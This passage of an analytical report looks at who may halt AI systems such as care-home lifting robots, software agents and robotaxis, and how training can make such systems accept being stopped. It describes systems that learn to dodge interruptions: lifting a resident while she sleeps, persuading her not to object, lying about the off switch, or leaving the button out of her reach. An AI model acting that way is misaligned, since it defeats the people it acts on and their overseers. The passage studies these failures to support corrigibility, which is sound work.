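This order makes sense for a robot whose performance has drifted from what its certifiers approved. But when a resident says "stop", the halt has to come first, because otherwise the robot could keep carrying her towards the chair through the first three steps. Eide and Holt also set no time limits for the steps, and they acknowledge that they have not tested the framework.

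A home could exploit the phrase "safe intermediate state" by registering the chair as the only such state on the route. Every stop would then end with the resident in the chair, where the home wanted her, and the log would show that the robot had obeyed. This could also happen without anyone intending it, since a robot that scores a point for each finished lift might learn to judge that the chair is the safest place to put her.

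A limit that an inspector can test would make this much harder. After a stop, the robot would have a fixed time to get her onto a supporting surface, and it could not bring her any closer to the chair unless she chose the chair. It could do so without her choosing the chair only if it couldn't get her back to the bed in time, and it would have to record each time this happened.

Suppose the robot needs 5 seconds to halt and ask, moves sideways at 10 centimetres a second, and takes 10 seconds to lower her onto the bed or the chair. The chair is 120 centimetres from the bed, so the crossing takes 12 seconds. A 25-second limit leaves the robot 10 seconds to travel back, which is enough from anywhere in the first 100 centimetres. It could put her in the chair without her agreement only in the last 2 seconds of the crossing.

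If she says "stop" at 100 centimetres and doesn't answer the robot's question, the rule requires the robot to return her to the bed, which takes 8 seconds longer than continuing to the chair. That could matter if she is in pain. The delay still seems acceptable because an inspector can check the rule from the robot's recorded position, without having to judge whether finishing the lift was "safer". A ceiling lift or a stair climber would need different numbers.

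The limit doesn't apply directly to the infusion pump, because continuous treatment has no destination. An equivalent limit might allow the pump to hold or reduce a dose but not increase it, and require a clinician to attend within a set time.

### Pausing, slowing down and handing over

Often the resident won't want to abandon the lift, but she may want to catch her breath or have the machine move more slowly. In *Intervenability as a Design Requirement for Autonomy and Oversight within Human-Centered AI*, Herrmann (2026) argues that systems should offer temporary interventions as well as an emergency stop. A driver might pause automatic parking while small children pass, take over the steering for a while, or change a setting such as speed. The automatic system stays active in the background and later resumes.

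Herrmann's main reason is that people avoid an emergency stop if restarting is slow and costly. They let the process run or find an unofficial way round it. Herrmann argues this without new data, but it is plausible. Suppose a home does 30 lifts each morning and residents stop one in five. If each restart takes a care worker ten minutes, the six stops use up an hour, compared with six minutes if each restart takes one minute. Losing an hour every morning would give the home a strong incentive to discourage residents from saying "stop".

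The right to stop a system already includes the power to pause it, since a pause is a stop that is easy to end. A slowdown is a mild override, because the action continues in a different form. If a woman tells a robot to stop lifting her, it could reasonably halt and then ask "Shall I go slower?", but slowing down instead of halting would disobey her.

A handover, in which a care worker takes the controls, helps only if someone is nearby and still knows how to do the job. Hospital staff told Sujan and colleagues that automation could erode the skills they would need when a machine failed. Staff may also be slow to notice the request among other alarms. Sujan and colleagues cite an estimate of over 1,000 alarms per shift in intensive care. Gao and colleagues conclude that a robot needs a safe way to wait if the handover could take longer than the situation allows. The robot should therefore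 wait with the resident on the mattress rather than in the air.

Herrmann would also let some systems resume by themselves. Lorry drivers sometimes switch off an automatic braking system because it reacts to cars joining the motorway, then forget to switch it back on. A button that suspended the system briefly would solve that problem. Automatic resumption suits the braking system because a lorry is in more danger while it is off, but it doesn't suit the lift, since a resident who has just said "stop" may be in more danger if the lift resumes.

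### What a halted software agent leaves behind

A software agent can't drop anyone, but it may have no single off switch. Suppose an AI agent is arranging the resident's move to a cheaper home. By the time she finds out and objects, it has emailed her doctor, paid a deposit and booked a van for Friday.

The agent consists of a model, which decides what to do, and an ordinary program, which holds the passwords and carries out the model's requests. The two usually run on different companies' servers. Perez identifies six places where someone could halt an agent like this.

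| Site | Who usually controls it | What a halt there may miss |
|---|---|---|
| The model | Model provider | Instructions it has already issued |
| Connections to tools and services | Operator | The program may retry or find another route |
| The program's server | Operator or cloud company | The program can start again elsewhere |
| The model's servers | Model provider | The program keeps running, with requests already under way |
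| The computer chips | Chip maker or regulator | Current export controls cover acquiring chips, not running them |
| The power supply | Utility or data centre | Effects elsewhere remain, and the agent's records may be damaged |

The list is incomplete. In the July 2026 incident at OpenAI, the agents communicated through a shared software repository, which Perez counts as another place to intervene.

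A halt at any of these sites would leave the email in the doctor's inbox, the deposit in the other home's account and the van booked for Friday. These effects are in other people's systems and don't depend on the agent still running. Reversing them takes new actions, such as asking the other home for a refund, which it may refuse.

For the resident, the most useful place to stop the agent is probably at its connections to tools and services. The operator can withdraw the passwords that the program uses for her case. This works whatever the model produces, and the agent can keep working for other residents. Shutting down the model's servers would affect all its other users. Cutting the power could also destroy the records she needs to find out what the agent did.

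Perez found no law in force that provides for halting an agent at several sites at once. The EU AI Act also leaves "safe state" undefined. A workable definition for this agent might be that it starts nothing new for her, cancels whatever it has not yet sent, and gives her a list of everything it has sent, ordered or paid for.

The rule against further progress applies here too. If money has left her account but not yet reached the other home, the agent should return it instead of completing the payment. But it should not cancel the van without asking, because cancelling can also do harm, and she may have objected only to the choice of home.

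### Who may restart

Machinery standards prohibit a machine from restarting by itself after an emergency stop. In the Siemens cell, an operator must clear the light beam or release the button, then confirm on a screen, before the robot may move. Both require a person to act, but a care home must also decide who may restart the system.

A halted lift should resume only after someone or something competent has made the necessary check and the resident has agreed to continue. Both are needed because she may be unable to see whether a strap is sound, and a care worker who can check the strap can't agree on her behalf.

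How thorough the check should be depends on why the lift stopped:

- **The robot misheard the television.** It checks the load on each strap, and her "carry on" is enough.
- **She wanted a rest or changed her mind.** The robot makes the same check whenever she is ready. She doesn't have to give a reason.
- **Something hurt or looked wrong.** A care worker examines her and the sling before asking whether she wants to try again.
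- **The robot injured her or malfunctioned.** It stays out of service until someone who isn't responsible for that morning's schedule has cleared it.

For the last case, ARC-2 has a recovery procedure. The robot first proposes actions that a person must confirm, then works under full supervision, and returns to normal use only after an audit of what went wrong. Eide and Holt warn that operators who expect a suspension to be permanent have a reason to avoid detection instead of fixing the fault. On a smaller scale, if every "stop" led to an audit, staff would try to keep residents from saying it.

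Aviation regulators use a similar approach for serious faults. American authorities grounded the Boeing 737 MAX in March 2019 after two crashes and set no date for its return. They lifted the ban in November 2020, but each aircraft needed specified corrections before it could fly. Perez finds no AI law with a comparable sequence. The EU AI Act, for instance, can require a care home to suspend a system but doesn't state the conditions for restarting it.

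The robot also has to look again before it resumes the lift, because the resident may have shifted in the sling since it planned its route. Gao and colleagues distinguish between reaching a safe state, restoring the conditions for the task and resuming it, and they warn against reusing an old plan without fresh observations. A software agent that resumes from an old plan might pay the same deposit twice.

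If a visitor stopped the lift because a strap looked loose, someone should find out what the visitor saw and check the strap. Restarting the lift should not require the visitor's agreement as well as the resident's, because a visitor who had gone home could then keep the resident in bed.

The robot should ask "Shall I continue?" only once. If it asked every ten seconds, many people would eventually say yes to make it stop asking. It should treat silence as a no and leave any further attempt to a care worker who can find out what is wrong. If a resident can't answer at all but there is good reason to move her, the care worker can restart the lift slowly and watch her while the sling is still slack. If she pulls away again, the robot should stop again.

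## When several people can stop the same system

A lifting robot that serves twenty residents could have twenty people able to stop it, and more if staff, relatives and visitors can too. They won't always agree. One resident may stop the robot while another is waiting for it to help her get to the toilet, a daughter may want her mother out of bed when her mother doesn't, and a stranger may stop the robot just because he can. A care home therefore needs a rule for combining different people's stops before it starts using the robot.

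### Four rules and their arithmetic

Suppose each of the twenty makes a false stop on 1% of days. If any one of them can halt the robot, there are no false stops on 0.99²⁰, or about 82%, of days, so the robot halts needlessly on about 18%. Now suppose a strap slips, four people are close enough to see it, and each fails to act half the time. All four fail in 0.5⁴, or about 6%, of cases.

The same assumptions give very different results under other rules.

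| Rule | Needless halts | Emergencies in which nobody stops the lift |
|---|---|---|
| Any one person suffices | 18% of days | 6% |
| Two people must press | Under 2% of days | 31% |
| The highest-ranking person decides | 1% of days | 50% |
| Each person may stop only what the robot is doing to her | 1% of days for each resident | 50% |

A quorum of two nearly eliminates needless halts, but it would leave the resident unable to stop the robot whenever she is alone with it. Under the last rule, the home still has a needless halt on 18% of days, but each one interrupts only the lift of the woman who caused it. However, nobody else can stop her lift if she fails to. Giving the care worker a stop as well cuts the failures from 50% to 25%, if the care worker is in the room.

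The 6% figure depends on the onlookers failing independently, which is unlikely when they are all looking at the same scene. Suppose that half of emergencies look alarming, so that each onlooker fails 10% of the time, and half look harmless, so that each fails 90% of the time. Each onlooker still fails half the time overall, but all four fail in about 33% of cases. Adding more onlookers helps little when an emergency looks harmless. Onlookers may also feel that it isn't their business, since, as Yu and colleagues point out, bystanders have no obligation to engage with a robot.

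Railways found a compromise between letting everyone stop a train and letting only one person do it. Perez describes the Metropolitan Railway's 1898 rule book, which required engine drivers, guards, gatekeepers and others likely to be near an obstruction to carry small explosive charges that clipped to the rail. A driver had to stop if the train set one off, whoever had put it there. A care home could similarly let any trained member of staff stop any lift, and let each resident stop her own.

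Designers of software agents face the same choice. *SARC* (2026), a framework for governing these agents, distinguishes actions that need every principal's approval from those that need only one's. If everyone must approve for an action to continue, any one of them can stop it. *SARC* requires the operator to choose the rule before deployment and sends cases the rule doesn't cover to a person. It rejects letting agents negotiate a solution among themselves, because nobody could audit the result. Sending unresolved cases to a person is sensible for a purchase order, but a resident in mid-air can't wait for a manager to respond. The robot therefore also needs a default, which should be to halt and put her down.

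### Why a stop is easier to share than a command

Critch and Krueger listed "shareable execution control" among their research directions in 2020. *When Single-User-Oriented LLM-based Assistants Involve Others* (2026), a review of AI assistants whose work affects people besides the user, still leaves conflicts among several principals to future work. But existing theory does offer a reason to treat stopping a system differently from commanding it.

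Fickinger, Zhuang and colleagues (2020), in *Multi-Principal Assistance Games*, studied a robot that serves several people at once. It doesn't know what they want, so it watches each person act and then maximises some combination of their payoffs, such as the sum. Each person cares about her own payoff, so she may gain by acting as though she wanted something else.

Suppose seven residents share a robot that can take them all to the garden, a concert or a card game. Three want the garden, two want the concert and two want the card game, and the robot chooses the option with the most support. If everyone answers honestly, they go to the garden. But if the two card players prefer the concert to the garden, they get a better result by asking for the concert, which then wins by four to three.

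A cleverer rule would not remove this problem. Fickinger and colleagues adapted a theorem that the philosopher Allan Gibbard proved in 1973. Their version applies when people care much more about what the robot does later than about what happens while it is watching them. In that case, a deterministic rule can give everyone a best strategy that doesn't depend on what the others do only if one person dictates the outcome or only two outcomes are possible.

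A stop control has two possible outcomes, since the lift either halts or carries on. If any one person can halt it, no one can do better than to press the button if they want the lift to halt and leave the button alone if they want it to continue. Choosing where the robot goes next has many possible outcomes, which gives people a reason to try the card players' trick.

Even with only two outcomes, people would learn to exaggerate their objections if the robot weighed how strongly they objected. The advantage of having two outcomes also disappears if stopping the robot gets a person something besides the halt. For example, a resident would have a reason to stop her neighbour's lift when nothing was wrong if she found that doing so brought the robot to her own bed sooner.

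In a follow-up paper, Fickinger, Critch and colleagues (2020) found a way around the theorem. If people obtain a large enough share of the benefit through their own actions, they do best by working for what they really want, and the robot can learn by watching them. This solution works worst for the people who depend most on the robot, such as a resident who can't get out of bed, because they obtain very little through their own actions.

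### The operator and the resident next door

When the resident wants to stop and the operator wants to finish, the single-principal position would let the operator decide, but the arguments from consent and non-domination favour the resident. The operator must also be able to stop the robot, for instance if the manufacturer has reported a faulty motor, even if the resident would rather carry on to her chair. So either of them should be able to halt the lift, and neither should be able to override the other's decision to stop.

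An operator can also use a stop against the people a machine is carrying. Neuman (2026), in *Waymo called the cops on teen riders, raising privacy concerns*, reports that the robotaxi company disabled a car and alerted the police because two 15-year-olds inside were allegedly drinking alcohol and shooting toy guns from it. The company may have had good reason, but passengers in a disabled car depend on its operator for what happens next, just as the resident does if the manager halts the robot while she is in the air. An operator's stop should therefore meet the same standard for a safe halt as the resident's own, and should not be used to detain her.

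Conflicts between residents are mostly about the robot's time. Suppose the resident halts her lift to wait for a phone call while the man next door needs the toilet. She is entitled to stop the lift, but not to keep the robot idle beside her bed. Once she is on the mattress and out of the sling, it can go to him. She should get the robot back after his turn, because if stopping sent her to the back of the queue, she might put up with a painful lift to keep her place.

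A robot can also make one person worse off by helping another. In *When Assisting One Disempowers Another*, Yang, Cakmak and colleagues (2025) simulated small grids containing a user, a bystander and an AI assistant that helped only the user, mainly by moving boxes. They measured each person's *empowerment*, meaning how much her moves influenced the state of the grid three steps later. They counted the bystander as disempowered if her empowerment was lower than it would have been with an assistant that moved at random.

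The assistant disempowered the bystander in 27% to 96% of grids, depending on its abilities and training objective. Both extremes came from assistants that could freeze her for three steps. The 96% rate came from the assistant trained to infer and serve the user's goal, possibly because it treated the bystander's movements as interference. The 27% rate came from the assistant trained to keep the user's options open.

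The simulated people followed fixed methods and never adapted to the assistant, and a cramped grid makes conflicts likely, so the percentages don't carry over to a care home. But in a care home, too, a bystander can lose out when there is nothing for her to stop. In one simulated layout, the bystander began trapped in a corner behind a box, and the assistant never moved it because that wouldn't have helped the user. A roommate whom the robot never gets round to lifting is in a similar position. She needs a claim to a turn, and a stop control can't give her one.

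Counting the bystander's empowerment equally with the user's raised her empowerment in 52% of the 106 layouts in which the original assistant had disempowered her, and made no significant difference in the rest. However, the user reached fewer goals. Yang and colleagues acknowledge that the theory does not determine how much weight each person should get.

Non-obstruction, which Carey and Everitt applied to a single human, suggests a minimum standard. The AI researcher Alex Turner, who proposed the idea, wrote of people as a single "we". With several people, the natural extension is to require it for each of them, whatever goal they might have:

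value to person *i* with the AI on ≥ value to person *i* with the AI off

This would rule out a robot that helped nineteen residents but made the twentieth wait an hour longer than she did when nurses lifted everyone. Taken literally, it would also rule out a robot that delayed a courier by five seconds, so the standard needs some tolerance for trivial losses.

The result also depends on what the AI is compared with. In the case of the woman trapped in the corner, the AI passes Turner's test, because she would be just as stuck with it off. It fails the test used by Yang and colleagues, because an assistant moving boxes at random would sometimes free her. To find out whether its robot neglects anyone, a home should therefore compare it with a robot that shares its time fairly, as well as with having no robot.

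### A daughter who disagrees

Relatives often know the resident better than the staff do, so they are good at interpreting an unclear signal. They are less reliable at judging what the resident wants without one. In 2006 David Shalowitz and colleagues reviewed 16 studies that asked patients which treatments they would want in hypothetical situations and asked their chosen or likely decision-makers to predict the answers. The predictions were right about 68% of the time. Choosing whether to stop a lift is simpler than choosing whether to accept a ventilator, but a relative on the telephone can't feel what the resident feels in the sling.

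In England and Wales, a relative with power of attorney over health and welfare can make only those decisions that the resident lacks the capacity to make. If the resident has capacity and says "stop", her daughter can't overrule her. If the resident lacks capacity, her daughter may be entitled to decide that the lift should go ahead, but the limits on restraint still apply. The robot should halt in both cases, because it can't assess capacity during a lift and the daughter can make her case once her mother is back on the mattress.

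The robot should give the daughter's "stop" more weight than her "carry on". If she sees her mother wince and calls out, the robot should pause and ask her mother. Her mother can then say she is fine and tell it to continue. This lets a relative add to the resident's protection but not remove it.

### What she said before she was ill

A resident with dementia may have left instructions that conflict with what she now seems to want. In *Life's Dominion* (1993), the legal philosopher Ronald Dworkin discussed Margo, a woman with Alzheimer's disease who happily spent her days painting and leafing through mystery novels. He asked what her carers should do if, while well, she had signed a document refusing life-saving treatment should she develop dementia.

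Dworkin distinguished *experiential* interests, in how life feels, from *critical* interests, in what makes a life good as a whole. In his view, only someone who can consider her life as a whole can judge her critical interests. Margo could do this when she signed the document but no longer can. He concluded that respecting her autonomy means following the document, even though she is enjoying herself.

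The legal scholar Rebecca Dresser replied in 1995 that many people don't think of their lives as a whole in this way, and that those who sign such documents seldom know what dementia will be like for them. A competent person can change her mind as she learns more, but Margo would be held to her earlier guess. Dresser thought carers should give priority to the interests Margo has now. The philosopher Agnieszka Jaworska took an intermediate position in 1999. She argued that many people with Alzheimer's can still value things, meaning that they think them worth wanting, long after they can no longer plan a life around them.

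The dispute is hardest to settle when the act is irreversible. In 2016 a Dutch nursing-home doctor ended the life of a 74-year-old woman with advanced dementia who had requested euthanasia in writing. The doctor put a sedative in her coffee without telling her, and her family held her when she moved to get up. A court acquitted the doctor in 2019, finding that the woman could no longer form a wish that would override her written request. The ruling will trouble anyone who thinks her movement might have been an objection, because nobody could ask her again.

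Halting a lift, by contrast, leaves every option open. Suppose the resident once wrote, "Get me up every morning, even if I complain." Some people with bipolar disorder write similar self-binding statements, asking doctors to treat them during a future episode even if they refuse at the time. Her instruction gives staff a good reason to encourage her and try again after breakfast, but the robot should still obey her "stop", since it can't tell the complaint she predicted from the pain of a newly broken hip. Even Dworkin could accept this, because her critical interests hardly depend on whether she gets up at eight or half past nine.

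If she stops every lift for a month, more is at stake, and the disagreement between Dworkin and Dresser matters again. Her carers have to decide whether to keep trying, with her earlier instruction as evidence of what she cared about. If she had instead said "Never put me in that machine", that instruction would be harder to respect if she now reaches for the sling with a smile. The robot has received no stop command, so people who know her have to decide this too.

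### Proving that you may stop it

*Trustworthy Agentic AI* (2026) distinguishes a *corrigible* agent, which defers to legitimate principals, from a *submissive* one, which follows anyone's instructions. An agent in one of the *Agents of Chaos* (2026) tests was submissive when it shut itself down for a stranger it mistook for its owner. A robot that halts for a resident who isn't a principal is not submissive, because it obeys her only about its own contact with her. It still needs some evidence that she is the person in the sling.

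| Evidence of standing | How a system could detect it | How it can mislead |
|---|---|---|
| Touch | The sling carries her weight, or she pushes the arm away | Someone leans on the machine |
| Presence | Her voice comes from the bed | The television says "stop" |
| Being affected | The decision names her or changes her care | Someone else quotes her case number |

Touch is the best of these for a lift, because a prankster can't easily fake being in the sling. For software, being affected is often the only evidence available, and the operator may have to check the person's identity. The check should be proportionate to the request, so pausing a cut to someone's care hours should need less proof than sending her records to a new address.

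Demanding proof also causes missed stops. Suppose that of 1,000 requests to stop, 960 come from people with standing and 40 from people without it. A check that wrongly rejects 5% of the genuine requests and catches 90% of the others prevents 36 needless halts but also rejects 48 genuine requests. That is a terrible trade-off for a lift but might be a good one for a command that moves money, which is another reason to keep stopping and commanding separate.

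The case for requiring no proof at all is clearest when Perez's child, who has no account, is alone with an overheating oven. Being there should be enough to let the child turn it off, because a fire could hurt the child, and anyone who can reach the oven could do worse to it than turn it off.

*Whose Side Is Your Agent On?* (2026) describes agents that make phone calls to dispute bills or book tables for their users, and warns that the person on the other end may flatter the agent, pressure it or invent urgency to win concessions. An agent should resist these tactics. But if a restaurant worker says "Stop calling me", she is asking only for the calls to end, and an agent that treated her request as another one would be harassing her.

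### Two men in front of a robotaxi

Some machines can be stopped by anyone, even though nobody decided that they should be. On a Saturday morning in September 2024, a Waymo robotaxi was waiting at a red light in San Francisco when a man stepped in front of it. According to SF Standard's *Viral video captures men trapping woman in Waymo* (2024), the 28-year-old passenger thought he was trying to make the car stop completely. He left and came back with a second man, and they demanded her phone number. SFist's *woman in driverless waymo harassed by bros wanting her phone number* (2024) quotes her as writing that they would not let her leave until she gave it to them.

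The passenger told KQED, a San Francisco broadcaster, that this lasted a few minutes while the car displayed a message that help was coming. After the men moved away, the car stayed where it was. She pressed a support button, staff asked whether she was all right, and the car drove on. Another video from the same few weeks showed a man and his dog stuck in a Waymo while two people drew on it with markers.

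Waymo called such events "exceedingly rare" and said it gave about 100,000 rides a week. But these events still happen, and some are more violent. Barmann (2026), in *Waymo Under Fire For July 4th Traffic Debacle*, reports that in May 2026 two vandals attacked a car with a passenger in the front seat and shattered its windscreen. For about ten minutes, the passenger couldn't sound the horn or get customer service to move the car.

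The men in 2024 needed no button or password to stop the car, because a car must not drive into people. Removing that power would be far worse than the harassment, but the car's designers can limit how much the stop covers. A pedestrian has a right not to be hit, but no right to control the passenger's journey. If the car has a clear way to reverse or drive round him, it should do so when the passenger asks. If it doesn't, she needs a person who answers at once. Her request to move away is a narrow override, like that of the wheelchair user who needed a delivery robot to clear the kerb ramp.

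### Where the simple rule breaks

Most of these cases fit the rule that anyone may stop what a system is doing to them but may not command it to do anything else. Under this rule, the resident can halt her own lift, the child can turn off the oven and the restaurant worker can end the calls, but the visitor has no power over somebody else's lift. The robotaxi is one exception, because stopping was the problem and the passenger needed the car to move.

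The rule also works badly for anything that carries several people. If each of 30 passengers on a driverless bus stopped it on 1% of journeys, the bus would be stopped on about 26% of them. Each passenger has standing because each is being carried, but the bus can't stop for one and continue for the rest. A reasonable version of the rule gives each passenger the right to get off at the next safe place, after which the bus goes on. Stopping a vehicle can also affect people outside it. San Francisco's mayor complained that immobilised robotaxis blocked key streets and brought traffic to a standstill on 4 July 2026.

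Software is usually easier to divide, but not always. In June 2026, as Perez recounts, the US government ordered Anthropic to bar foreign nationals from two of its most capable models. The company couldn't sort its users by nationality, so it withdrew the models from everyone and did not finish restoring them until 1 July. If an operator can't separate one person's case from the others, that person's stop either does nothing or affects everyone. An operator that decides about people's benefits or care should therefore make their cases separable before anybody needs to stop one.

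Systems that protect other people from the person they act upon are the hardest case. An alcohol interlock, for example, won't let a car start until the driver passes a breath test. Letting the driver switch it off would endanger other road users. She shouldn't have the power to stop it, but she should have a quick way to challenge a faulty reading.

Operators could easily abuse this exception by describing almost any restraint as protection for others. The law on infectious disease suggests a limit. In England, a magistrate can order a patient with infectious tuberculosis to stay in hospital but not to take the drugs. The order protects other people by restricting where she goes, and she still decides what doctors do to her body. Similarly, a home worried about a resident who lashes out during lifts could have staff and her roommate stand clear, and would have no reason to disconnect her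 stop.

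## Training a system to accept the stop

An engineer can wire a switch into a lifting robot so that the resident in its sling can stop it but can't give it any other orders. A system that learns from rewards and examples has to learn to treat her instructions this way, and its training can also teach it to keep her from stopping it. Developers of language models already publish rules about whose instructions their models should follow, and those rules show roughly what the resident could expect from such a model today.

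### Whose instructions count

*Claude's Constitution* (Askell, Carlsmith and colleagues, 2026) describes how Anthropic wants its model Claude to behave. Claude has three kinds of principal: Anthropic, the operators who build products with the model, and the users who talk to it. Claude should generally trust them in that order, and should usually follow the operator when an operator and a user disagree. It should be honest and considerate towards other people and take their interests into account, but their instructions don't carry the same weight. If Claude is translating a conversation, for example, the person who asked for the translation is a principal and the other speaker is not.

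An operator may limit what Claude does for users but may not turn it against them. Whatever the operator says, Claude should by default tell users what it can't help with, so that they can look elsewhere, and give them basic safety information if a life is at risk. It should not manipulate them with threats or false urgency, or deny being an AI to a user who sincerely asks. In the care home, though, the user is the care worker with the tablet. The resident has the more general protection that Claude should not follow operator instructions that would cause significant harm to third parties, but a sore hip might not count as significant harm.

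Anthropic has the clearest power to stop Claude. Claude's constitution says that if the company asks Claude to pause, Claude should comply even if it disagrees, because doing nothing "is rarely going to be harmful". That is a fair assumption about a chatbot, but a robot holding somebody in the air cannot safely do nothing. Askell and colleagues acknowledge that the constitution is for general-access models and may not fully fit specialised ones.

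OpenAI revised its equivalent document, the Model Spec, on 29 October 2026. OpenAI's *An updated Model Spec for more capable and beneficial AI* presents it as guidance built around five values. According to Newsroom America's *OpenAI Updates Model Spec Around Five Core Values* (2026), OpenAI sets the boundaries, developers direct their applications within them, and users direct the model's work within the limits set by both. One of the values, care, includes attending to the circumstances of the people affected. But OpenAI doesn't want its models to pursue the general good on their own initiative. In March 2026 it explained that benefiting humanity is the company's goal, while the models should follow the chain of command.

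In *OpenAI Updates Its Model Spec*, Mowshowitz (2026) compared the new version with the old and found the chain of command basically unchanged. A new section requires models to support oversight, correction and shutdown. OpenAI also moved its rule on controlling side effects from "root" level, where neither developers nor users can override it, to user level, where a user can explicitly waive it. Mowshowitz notes that this may make no practical difference. Still, it is odd to let the user waive this rule, because side effects often fall on other people.

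Neither ranking includes a person who is only acted upon. Since a care home could withdraw its own instruction to obey a resident's "stop", the developer would have to put that instruction in the rules that operators can't remove. A single sentence could require the system to stop what it is doing to a person as soon as it safely can when that person asks. It would need exceptions for fires and for systems such as alcohol interlocks.

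Anthropic already has part of the reasoning for such a rule. Askell and colleagues consider a message that tells Claude not to swear and claims to come from the operator, but might be from the user. They say Claude can comply, because it would do the same if a user asked. A request for more caution needs less checking than a request to unlock a behavior. They don't apply this reasoning to third parties, but a resident's "stop" is also a request to do less.

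### How stops distort learning

Even a system whose developer tells it to accept stops may learn to avoid them. In *Safely Interruptible Agents* (2016), Laurent Orseau and Stuart Armstrong described a warehouse robot that can sort boxes indoors or fetch them from outside. Fetching is more valuable, but when it rains, someone has to shut the robot down and carry it in. The robot loses reward on those days, so it may learn to stay indoors, which nobody intended. Orseau and Armstrong called a learner *safely interruptible* if it ends up behaving as though nobody would interrupt it.

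Whether a learner has this property depends on how it estimates the value of an action. An *on-policy* learner counts what it actually does next, including what somebody makes it do. An *off-policy* learner can count the best thing it could have done next. Sarsa is a standard on-policy method and Q-learning a standard off-policy one. After each action, they move their estimate of its value towards these targets (leaving out the usual discount on later rewards):

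Sarsa: r + Q(s′, a′)

Q-learning: r + max Q(s′, a)

Here r is the immediate reward, s′ is the situation the action led to, and Q is the current estimate of an action's value. Sarsa uses a′, the action that came next, while Q-learning uses whichever available action a has the highest estimate.

Suppose a lifting robot scores 10 for finishing a resident's lift, 8 for finishing her neighbour's, and nothing for a lift that ends back in bed. The resident stops 40% of her lifts, and each time the controls make the robot lower her. Sarsa values starting her lift at 0.6 × 10 + 0.4 × 0 = 6, so the robot learns to lift her neighbour first. Q-learning values her lift at 10 because it uses the value of the best action once she is in the air, which is to carry on.

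The robot might have two other options. It could start while she is asleep, when she stops only 5% of lifts. Or it could first warn her that stopping will make her late for breakfast, which cuts her stops to 10% but loses the robot half a point for the time it takes.

| What the robot does | Lifts stopped | Value under Sarsa | Value under Q-learning |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lifts her while she is asleep | 5% | 9.5 | 10 |
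| Warns her about breakfast, then lifts her | 10% | 8.5 | 9.5 |
| Lifts her neighbour first | 0% | 8 | 8 |
| Lifts her while she is awake | 40% | 6 | 10 |

Under Sarsa, the robot learns to lift her while she is asleep. If the home forbids that, it learns to talk her out of objecting, and if the home forbids that too, it leaves her until later. Q-learning removes all three incentives, but it gives the robot no reason to wait until she wakes up, so the home would still need a rule against lifting people who are asleep.

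This works only if the robot's data record that the controls made it lower her. If they record that it tried to carry on and ended up at the mattress, the value of carrying on falls to 6, and a robot trained with Q-learning will avoid her as well.

A Q-learning system also has to learn what happens when nobody interrupts it. In Orseau and Armstrong's proof, interruptions therefore sometimes have no effect, but the chance of this shrinks towards zero as the system gains experience. That is acceptable for a robot moving boxes in the rain, but a care home can't let its robot ignore a woman's "stop" to help it learn. If she stops nearly every lift, the robot will have to practise uninterrupted lifts with a weighted dummy or in simulation.

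A more basic problem is that rain has nothing to do with how well a robot handles boxes, whereas the resident may be stopping the robot because the sling hurts. A robot that learns as though she had never stopped it will go on hurting her. The home therefore has to make sure that how often she stops the robot doesn't affect when it serves her, but that the reason she or a care worker reports does change how it lifts her.

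Developers usually train language models with methods closer to Sarsa, rewarding a model for complete runs of its own behaviour. Orseau and Armstrong showed that a small change makes Sarsa safely interruptible too: it learns from the action it would have taken without the interruption. This change is harder to apply to a software agent halted midway through a long task, because nobody knows how the rest of the task would have gone. Discarding the interrupted runs only partly solves the problem because, in the robot's case, the remaining runs would come disproportionately from mornings when the resident was asleep.

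### What each remedy takes for granted

One remedy is to put the resident's welfare into the robot's objective, with enough weight that the robot gains by waiting for her. This would also discourage the robot from hurting her when she can't object. But the remedy assumes that designers can measure her welfare, perhaps from her face or her pulse. A robot that scores well on that measure may calculate that she is better off if it carries on.

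Another is to give the stop absolute priority over the task, as Nayebi (2025), in *Core Safety Values for Provably Corrigible Agents*, proposes. Ordinary training merges everything a developer wants into one learned score, so a large enough reward for the task can outweigh obedience. Nayebi instead gives the agent five separate scores, in order of priority:

1. Waiting for the human's decision.
2. Keeping the off switch working.
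3. Telling the truth.
4. Avoiding irreversible effects.
5. Doing the task.

The scores are ranked by priority, so the second matters only when options tie on the first. An agent gets +1 on the first score for waiting and −1 for acting without permission or switching itself off. The first score has enough weight that no gain on the task could make up for a loss on it.

Unlike the robot in the off-switch game, Nayebi's agent waits for the human's decision no matter how much the human knows, and even if the human sometimes chooses irrationally. The third score, for honesty, matters because the agent could otherwise keep the button connected but lie to the human about what pressing it would do. Nayebi notes that safe interruptibility does not ensure honesty.

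The scheme includes only one human, so designers would have to add the resident. That shouldn't create contradictions if she and the operator can each only halt the robot, since it can obey both by stopping when either asks. Contradictions would arise if the first score also covered the operator's other commands, because "carry on" would then have the same priority as the resident's "stop".

Absolute priority doesn't guarantee a good outcome. Nayebi proves that a corrigible agent can still leave the human worse off on average, and that the five scores avoid this if shutting down is acceptable and the human asks for it whenever continuing looks worse. The scores also have to be learned, and small errors in them give the agent a small chance of breaking the rules. Nayebi concludes that much of the remaining difficulty is getting training data that cover enough situations. If the data contain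 only clear voices, the robot may give absolute priority to every "stop" it recognises but keep lifting a woman because it doesn't recognise her slurred "stop".

A third approach is to train the system not to care when shutdown comes. Thornley's theorems give conditions under which agents will interfere with a shutdown button, so a safe agent must violate at least one of them. It could violate the condition that an agent can rank any two prospects or treat them as equal. An agent without complete rankings can have a *preferential gap*, which is different from indifference. If a robot is indifferent between a stopped lift and a finished one, one extra point for finishing makes it prefer to finish, which gives it a reason to discourage her from stopping it. If it has a preferential gap between them, the extra point doesn't create a preference. People have such gaps too. Someone torn between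 becoming a musician and becoming a lawyer probably won't choose law because the firm offers another £100 a year.

Thornley and co-authors tested a way to train agents to accept being stopped in *Towards Shutdownable Agents via Stochastic Choice* (2024). Their agents collected coins in a small grid and could press a button that delayed shutdown. An agent received less reward each time it repeated a run length, so it did best by varying the length at random and collecting as many coins as it could within each length. The agents learned to do both.

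Those agents were tiny, and the method would need changes for a care home. The resident's stop ends one lift, after which the robot goes to the next room, so designers would have to treat each lift as a separate run. The robot would also have to practise with the sling empty, because the method rewards it for sometimes ending a run early. And a robot that is indifferent to being stopped has no incentive to make stopping easy. It would not disconnect the resident's button to finish more lifts, but it might leave the button out of her reach.

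### How far the lesson carries

The remaining approach is to train the system on examples of people stopping it, each paired with the right response. Developers can do this with the language models they already have, but they need the system to respond correctly in situations that the examples don't cover as well.

Kutasov and colleagues at Anthropic reported some success with older Claude models in *Teaching Claude Why* (May 2026). Training a model directly on cases resembling a test improved its score on that test but not its results in separate audits. Training it to advise people facing ethical dilemmas worked better and cut its own misbehaviour on one set of fictional dilemmas to about zero. Training on documents about the constitution and on stories of AIs behaving well also helped.

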